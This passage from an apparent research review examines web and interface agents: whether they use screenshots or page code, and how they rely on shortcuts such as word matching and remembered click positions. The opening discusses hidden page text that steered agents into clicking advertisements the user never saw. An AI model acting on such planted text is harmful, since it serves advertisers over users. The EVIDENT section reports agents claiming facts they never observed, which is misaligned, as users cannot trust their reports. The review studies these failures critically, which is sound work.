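The fact that the agents didn't click the painted button is weak evidence on its own that they ignored the picture. Operator, which reads pixels, didn't click it either, because it always used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page. The other agents could use that link too, and an agent that has found it has no need to click an advertisement for the same subscription, even if it can see the advertisement.

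The hidden text is more informative because it changed the page's structure but not what was visible on screen. The agents went from never clicking to clicking in nearly every run, so the structure clearly influenced them. Advertisers could therefore steer agents with text that the user never sees.

Nitu and colleagues used version 0.1.41 of Browser Use with its default settings, but do not say whether those settings gave the agents screenshots. Two copies of Browser Use's documentation give different defaults. In the *agent settings* page, the agent always receives screenshots, while in the other copy it receives one only on request. It is unclear which default version 0.1.41 had.

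In the study's video test, a discount code appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video, and GPT-4o found it in one of ten runs. The researchers attribute this success to the agent staying on the page long enough to catch the right frames. If the code was nowhere in the page's text, at least one screenshot must have reached the model. When the researchers added hidden text describing the video, all three models used the text and ignored the video.

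The Browser Use agents therefore probably had some access to pixels, but the study cannot show how much they used them. It also did not test whether the models could read the painted button from a screenshot alone, as Zhang and colleagues did with their items. An agent that selects elements from the DOM might have read "Order Now" in the picture but found no clearly labelled element to select. Repeating the runs with screenshots switched off would show whether they made any difference.

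### Evidence from newer agents

Zhang and colleagues' main results come from four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They also tested three closed models, all from OpenAI, but only on the original 310 items, which exclude the live web pages. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.4, in June 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on later models.

They argue that the problem will not simply disappear in the next generation of models, because Qwen3-VL-30B had a larger gap on web text than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But these two models differ in generation, design and size, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a trend. GPT-5.4, by contrast, had a smaller gap than the older GPT-4o.

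Screenshots still matter to agents that also receive text. *CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in psychology experiments on web pages, found that removing screenshots cut scores by 31% to 53% on four tasks. One of the largest drops came in a task on recognising fraudulent messages, even though the page text contained everything the agent needed. According to *CogArena*, agents probably use screenshots to navigate the interface and may not read the content from them. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) also reports that web agents do worse without screenshots, though the drop is usually smaller when they have other tools.

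These findings are compatible with the Perception-Fusion Gap. An agent can use the screenshot to locate a form and still copy a field's value from the page code. So even if removing the screenshot greatly lowers an agent's performance, the agent may still make errors when the screenshot and the page code disagree.

Recent work has moved in opposite directions. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several kinds of device, uses only screenshots in its main tests because many applications do not supply clean structure. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent that works mainly from the program's state and hands control to a screen-reading model on only 1.1% of its steps. With Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles, the agent scored 61.6% of the available credit on a benchmark of long desktop tasks, compared with 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Both kinds of agent still need to check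 for stale information, because the program's state and the screen can change after the agent reads them.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents' answers were supported by what the agents had seen. Each of its 220 tasks lists the facts an agent must observe to justify an answer. Commercial and open agents often gave answers that appeared successful without having observed those facts, or made claims that went beyond them. In one case, an agent attributed a statement about burnout to a medical website, although the statement did not appear on any page the agent had opened.

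Nam and colleagues attribute such answers to the model's own knowledge, a different source of error from the page code. But their evaluation looks for evidence only in the screenshots. If an agent also read the page code, a correct value copied from it would count as unsupported unless it was visible in a screenshot. Changing that value in the code and rerunning the task would show whether the answer came from the code or from the model's memory.

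## Interface agents that match words or recall actions

An agent that works only from screenshots can still choose where to click without understanding the screen, although it can't copy an outdated price from the page code. It has to turn an instruction such as "click Save" into a position on the screen, a step called grounding. In the usual test, a model receives one screenshot and one instruction, and its answer is correct if the predicted point falls inside the target's box.

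An agent could do well on this test by using at least two shortcuts. It could find the instruction's words on the screen and click them, which works as long as the instruction names the target. It could also click where the requested kind of control usually is, such as the bottom right for a "Confirm" button.

### Naming a target and describing its position

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is a test that varies the screen and the instruction independently. It uses 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of saved web pages and recorded tasks. Since the saved files include the page code, the researchers could alter each page and take a new screenshot. The test includes the original page, a version at 70% browser zoom, one with smaller text, and one with a new visual style and reordered buttons.

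Each version came with two instructions for the same target. A direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), while a relational one describes its position relative to a landmark ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

The three models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, each have seven billion parameters. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks. All three score between 88% and 93% on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding benchmark.

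| Model | Direct, normal size | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, normal size | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Describing the target by its position lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the largest drop, but it scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-v2, so the standard score did not reveal this weakness.

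Ambiguous instructions may account for some of the drop. The software used the control nearest to the target as the landmark, but another control could be even closer to that landmark. If two buttons sit above "Email", for example, "the button above 'Email'" could mean either. The researchers reviewed every item by hand and rejected ambiguous ones, but they don't report a human score, which would show how clear the remaining instructions were.

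### A shortcut or a missing skill

These results could mean that the models match words, or that they can't work out spatial relations. These two problems would lead to different mistakes. If the instruction is to click the button above "Email", a model that matches words would click "Email" itself, while a model that confuses above with below would click the button below it.

Wang and colleagues found examples of both kinds of error but did not count them. One model had to click the "First Name" text box but clicked the label above it. In another case, the model had to click the link to the left of "Side effects". It named the correct link in its written reasoning, then clicked a link on the right.

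Written reasoning provides some evidence that UI-TARS-1.5-7B has part of the skill needed to follow relational instructions. Its accuracy was 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones when it answered immediately, and 48.7 points lower when it reasoned first. GTA1-7B did worse with reasoning in every condition, but it has no reasoning format of its own, and the researchers gave it a prompt adapted from UI-TARS-1.5-7B's.

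Shortcut learning could also explain why the models lack this skill. If nearly all training instructions name their target, a model can reach a low loss by matching words and gains little from learning what "above" means. The test on relational instructions would then measure a skill that training never required. Counting clicks on the landmark would show how often the models still match words instead of using the relation.

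Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on interfaces damages spatial reasoning and that reinforcement learning restores it, because relational accuracy fell from 45.0% to 35.0% and then rose to 65.8% along the chain of three models. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models' training data also differed and UI-TARS-1.5, whose training recipe is unpublished, may already have been trained with reinforcement learning.

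### What the zoom test shows

At 70% zoom, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons, which covered three models and two kinds of instruction, with and without reasoning. Across all 12, 485 answers changed from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models remember absolute positions at a fixed scale. Some clicks landed where the target had been at normal size, as this explanation predicts, but they do not say how many. The smaller target size is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. At 70% zoom, a target covers about half its former area (0.7² = 0.49), so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss.

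Reordering the buttons tests more directly for remembered positions, since a model that clicks where a button used to be should now hit the wrong one. But reordering caused a significant drop in only 1 of 12 comparisons. It changed about as many answers as zoom did (14.9% against 15.5%), but 320 of the 698 changes were improvements. These results show that the models' answers are unstable. Unless most targets stayed in place when the buttons moved, they are also evidence against position memory as the main cause of the models' errors.

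### Fine-tuning on altered pages

Training on pages that vary in size and style should make those features less useful as cues. Wang and colleagues tried this on UI-TARS-1.5-7B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, in this case equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. None of their training sets improved average accuracy.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Accuracy on unaltered pages |
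|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | – | 63.3% |
| 6,500 altered examples | Not stated | 63.1% |
| 25,000 altered examples | 1 | 62.9% |
| 25,000 real examples from other datasets | 1 | 62.9% |
| 25,000 altered examples | 3 | 61.4% |

Most of these losses are tiny. With 390 steps under each of four conditions, 0.2 points is about three answers out of 1,560. The clearest loss came after three passes through the larger set, which also lowered one ScreenSpot-v2 desktop score by about 6 points. The researchers attribute the harm to the larger amount of data, but a single pass through the same 25,000 examples did much less damage, so repetition probably contributed too.

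More importantly, the training did not help with zoom, even when the training pages included zoomed ones. Before training, zoom lowered the model's score by 5.6 points on direct instructions and 5.4 on relational ones. Afterwards, the drops were 5.5 to 5.9 points and 5.4 to 6.0 points, respectively.

Editing the images reduced a shortcut in robots because it broke the link between a task and its camera angle. Changing a page's size or style does not break the link between the instruction's words and the target, so word matching would still work on the altered pages. The training set would need many relational instructions to make word matching fail, and the researchers do not say how many theirs contained. They also acknowledge that a different training method might succeed where this small one failed.

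### Many descriptions of one element

People can refer to the same button by its name, its icon, the panel it is in or what is beside it. In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models click the same place however an element is described. They chose one element in each of 100 Windows screenshots and used GPT-4.1 to write and check descriptions of it. After a manual review, they had 1,712 instructions, about 17 per element.

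One of their measures is how far a model's clicks spread out. For the *K* instructions that refer to one element, it is

d = (1/K) · Σ ‖c_k − c̄‖ / diag(b)

where c_k is the click for instruction *k*, c̄ the average of all the clicks, and diag(b) the diagonal of the element's box. A model that always clicked the same wrong button would have a perfect score of 0, so the researchers also counted clicks outside the box. They tested 12 models, five of which appear below.

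| Model | Spread of clicks | Missed, varied descriptions | Missed, clear descriptions reworded | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator | 0.32 | 13.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.30 | 20.6% | 2.5% | 61.6% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 0.32 | 22.6% | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.45 | 41.2% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 1.04 | 77.4% | 7.6% | 39.5% |

Jandial and colleagues describe Operator as the least sensitive model. That is true of its misses, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B's clicks were slightly less spread out. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional software, did not predict how the models ranked on sensitivity. The ScreenSpot-Pro score of 61.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is doubtful because two other papers in this section report about 41% or 42%, but even those scores are higher than Operator's.

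The column for reworded descriptions shows that the models rarely missed when the researchers added spelling mistakes, replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased the clearest instructions. If these changes affected the target's own name, the models can't have been matching exact words. They could still have been matching the meaning of a phrase to a visible label, which is a more flexible version of the same shortcut.

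Misses became more common as the descriptions became less specific, and the least specific ones gave only a position. This agrees with the results on relational instructions, but the two studies rank the models differently. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed half as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these varied descriptions, yet it was 10 points less accurate on the web pages' relational instructions. Many of the varied descriptions also include a visual detail such as an icon, which UI-TARS-1.5-7B may use. Its lower miss rate weakens the argument that training on interfaces damaged its understanding in general.

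The miss rates are higher than an ordinary user would encounter because the researchers chose elements that are easy to confuse with others. They also built a system that searches for instructions a given model gets wrong. People judged up to 84% of the instructions it found to be correct descriptions, so most of these failures were model errors rather than faulty instructions. Jedi-7B also failed on 75% of the instructions that UGround-V1-7B got wrong, but Operator failed on only 12.5%, about its usual rate.

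### Removing the target from the screen

In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether interface agents recall where to click. They evaluated 18 open agents on five benchmarks of phone, web and desktop tasks, then ran closer tests on agents with seven or eight billion parameters. For these, they used steps that each agent had originally got right, and usually gave it a short instruction for the step as well as the user's overall goal.

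They altered the screenshot in three ways. Masking put a black 50-pixel block over the target, editing filled the area in from the surrounding pixels, and the third method enlarged the quarter of the screen containing the target to full size. They then measured how often the agent clicked within 50 pixels of its original position and how far its success rate fell.

| Agent | Target edited out: same position | Target edited out: fall in success | Quarter enlarged: same position | Quarter enlarged: fall in success |
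|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.7% | 7.7 points | 95.6% | 96.2 points |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 83.5% | 13.7 points | 86.0% | 98.8 points |
| Aguvis-7B | 97.2% | 1.8 points | 0.7% | 47.0 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.7% | 27.2 points | 0.8% | 56.6 points |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.8% | 41.0 points | 0.4% | 38.9 points |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 39.1% | 42.6 points | 0.7% | 40.5 points |

Cheng and colleagues interpret a click on the missing target as spatial memory, but an agent could often infer the target's position from the rest of the screen without recalling anything from training. If someone erased the 8 from a phone's keypad, anyone could still point to its place between the 7 and the 9. A 50-pixel patch may also leave part of a wide button visible. An agent that clicks an empty space is still making a mistake, because it should notice that the control is gone.

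Enlarging part of the screen is a better test of recall because the target usually moves but stays visible. The two OS-Genesis agents kept clicking the old coordinates and failed almost every time. This looks like strong evidence that they ignored the screenshot, provided they had no other source of coordinates, such as a text list of screen elements that the researchers left unchanged. Cheng and colleagues used each agent's official prompt but do not say what the prompts included besides the screenshot.

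The other nine agents in this test returned to the old position at most 6% of the time. Aguvis-7B, for example, clicked in the expected place when its target was missing but followed the target when it was visible, so it was not replaying a remembered click. Its success still fell by 47 points, possibly because it relied on the overall layout, which the enlargement removed.

In another test, UI-TARS-7B-SFT got 15.1% of steps right with neither a screenshot nor a step instruction. The scoring was generous, because a click counted if its distance from the target was no more than 14% of the screen's normalised size. A circle of that radius covers about 6% of the screen (π × 0.14²), so even random clicks would sometimes succeed, and clicks in popular places would succeed more often. The agent therefore has some knowledge of likely actions. With the masked screenshot, it got 53.8% right, so the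 picture still contributed most of its success.

### False instructions and steps that one input can settle

For the text tests, Cheng and colleagues used steps that required the agent to type something or open an app. When they replaced the step instruction with "Click the Amazon APP", GUI-Owl-7B's success fell by 97.7 points and Aguvis-7B's by 6.6. They consider the larger fall better because it shows that the agent follows instructions, and they attribute the smaller one to visual memory.

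This conflict test has no agreed right answer. If the prompt still included the user's overall goal, an agent could sensibly ignore an unrelated step. For example, someone who asked an agent to write an email would not want it to open a shopping app.

The structural tests cover actions such as scrolling, waiting, pressing the back or home button and declaring the task complete. Cheng and colleagues say an agent has a **visual shortcut** if it can still choose the right action from the current screen alone, and an **action shortcut** if it can do so from the step instruction alone. Their scores appear to be the percentage of steps the agent still got right.

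| Agent | Action | Screen alone | Instruction alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aguvis-7B | Press back or home | 99.6 | 94.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | Declare completion | 89.2 | 0.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Wait | 72.2 | 97.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Declare completion | 73.2 | 98.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Press back or home | 1.8 | 2.2 |

These definitions do not distinguish a shortcut from a step that can be solved from one input alone. If the instruction is "press the back button", an agent can choose the action without a screenshot. Under these definitions, Aguvis-7B has both shortcuts when it presses back or home, which would mean it relies only on the screen and also only on the instruction. The more natural reading is that either input is enough and the agent can use whichever it has.

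A low score on both tests is also ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues conclude that GUI-Owl-7B combines its inputs, and they may be right. But the model may also perform poorly when part of the prompt is missing, even if the rest is enough to determine the action.

Whether an agent declares a task complete should depend on both the goal and the screen. The tests lack a control for this, because completion was correct at every step in this group. An agent that declared completion whenever it lacked information would score 100. In a useful test, the agent would be told that it had finished while the screen showed an unsent form, and the test would measure how often it stopped. The test would also need to include finished tasks, so that an agent could not pass by never stopping.

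*Agent-ScanKit* gives good evidence that many agents fail to react when a target disappears, and possible evidence that two of them recall coordinates. It does not establish its broader conclusion that memorisation often outweighs reasoning.

### BAMI: choosing again among possible targets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAMI*, try to correct grounding errors without retraining the grounding model. To find out where a model might have clicked instead, they covered random parts of a screenshot, repeated the prediction 300 times and mapped the results. They then examined 50 errors that TianXi-Action-7B had made on ScreenSpot-Pro:

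- In 27, the model was drawn to a similar area or misled by the wording (**ambiguity bias**).
- In 10, it identified the right target but clicked slightly off it (**precision bias**).
- In 7, it did not seem to recognise the target at all.
- The remaining 6 did not fit a pattern.

The researchers attribute the ambiguity to these models writing coordinates one digit at a time. If the correct value is 789, 189 has one wrong digit and 801 has three, although 801 is far closer on the screen. The usual training loss scores each digit without regard to this distance. That scoring could explain some large misses, but not why a wrong click should land on a similar-looking button more often than on an empty area. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing how the model writes coordinates.

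BAMI handles each click in four steps:

1. The grounding model predicts a box for the target. The software hides that box and asks again, until it has two or three candidates.
2. A second model chooses among them. Its prompt tells it to consider what each element does, to compare it with common interface patterns and to prefer interactive elements to plain text.
3. The software crops the screenshot around the chosen box, keeping 50% to 70% of the image.
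4. It repeats the process on the crop and clicks the centre of the final box.

The preference for interactive elements is aimed at errors like the click on the "First Name" label. On ScreenSpot-Pro, BAMI improved all four models the researchers tried:

| Grounding model | Without BAMI | With BAMI |
|---|---:|---:|
| UGround-7B | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.8% | 51.9% |
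| TianXi-Action-7B | 51.9% | 57.8% |

Cropping alone raised TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy to 55.2%, and choosing among candidates alone raised it to 54.3%. The full method reached 57.8% with GPT-5 as the second model but only 55.3% with the weakest one tested, almost the same as cropping alone. Much of the benefit from choosing therefore depends on the second model's knowledge. A local version that doesn't need GPT-5 reached 56.2%, but Zhang and colleagues trained its second model on 128,000 examples, so only the grounding model was used without retraining.

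The method makes four to six grounding predictions and two choices for every click. It also can't help if the right element isn't among the candidates.

BAMI's gains do not show that the models rely less on shortcuts, because the researchers did not test it on relational instructions or on several descriptions of the same element. Enlarging the picture should help most on benchmarks like ScreenSpot-Pro, which has very small targets on large screens. Cropping could make relational instructions harder to follow by removing the landmark they mention. When Jandial and colleagues gave models a close crop around the target, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's miss rate rose from 20.6% to 33.2%, although OS-Atlas-7B's fell slightly.

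### Whether better visual grounding predicts generalisation

If relying on shortcuts makes models fail in new situations, models that make better use of images should do better in those situations. Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, measured how consistently models' beliefs matched what they saw during long tasks. Models with more consistent matches tended to perform better on out-of-distribution data, and the correlation was strong (r = 0.83, p = 0.003). It held on three benchmarks and after accounting for differences in model capacity.

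They call this a behavioural law, which is too strong. The correlation and its p-value together imply only about ten data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. A correlation across models also can't show that better grounding caused the better generalisation, since good training could improve both. In R2R, one of the benchmarks, an agent follows directions through a building, which is quite different from clicking a named button.

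*BiGrounder* (2026) comes closer to an experiment because it compares grounding models with the same planner (the model that decides each next step). It reports that its own four-billion-parameter model had the highest success rate on both sets of online tasks, though the gains were modest. Its model also did particularly well on benchmarks with complex or indirect instructions. Better grounding can therefore improve performance on whole tasks, but the comparison does not show whether the improvement came from less reliance on shortcuts.

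The training method seems to affect how far skill at interface grounding transfers to other tasks. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) found that training models to locate interface elements could improve how they inspect charts and other detailed images. But when reinforcement learning rewarded only the final outcome, better grounding did not necessarily improve perception of other images.

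Low success on long tasks is weak evidence of poor generalisation. On GUI-Odyssey, a phone benchmark, UI-TARS-7B-SFT got 65.3% of steps right but completed only 1% of tasks. The tasks average about 15 steps, so if errors were independent, that step accuracy would give a completion rate of about 0.1%. The length of the tasks is therefore enough to explain the low completion rate, although Cheng and colleagues attribute such drops to agents being tied to their training data.

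Newer models score much higher on the standard tests. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that its 27-billion-parameter model scores 97.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 76.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The report's five grounding benchmarks do not include *GUI-Perturbed*, so these scores do not show whether the model can reliably find the button above "Email".
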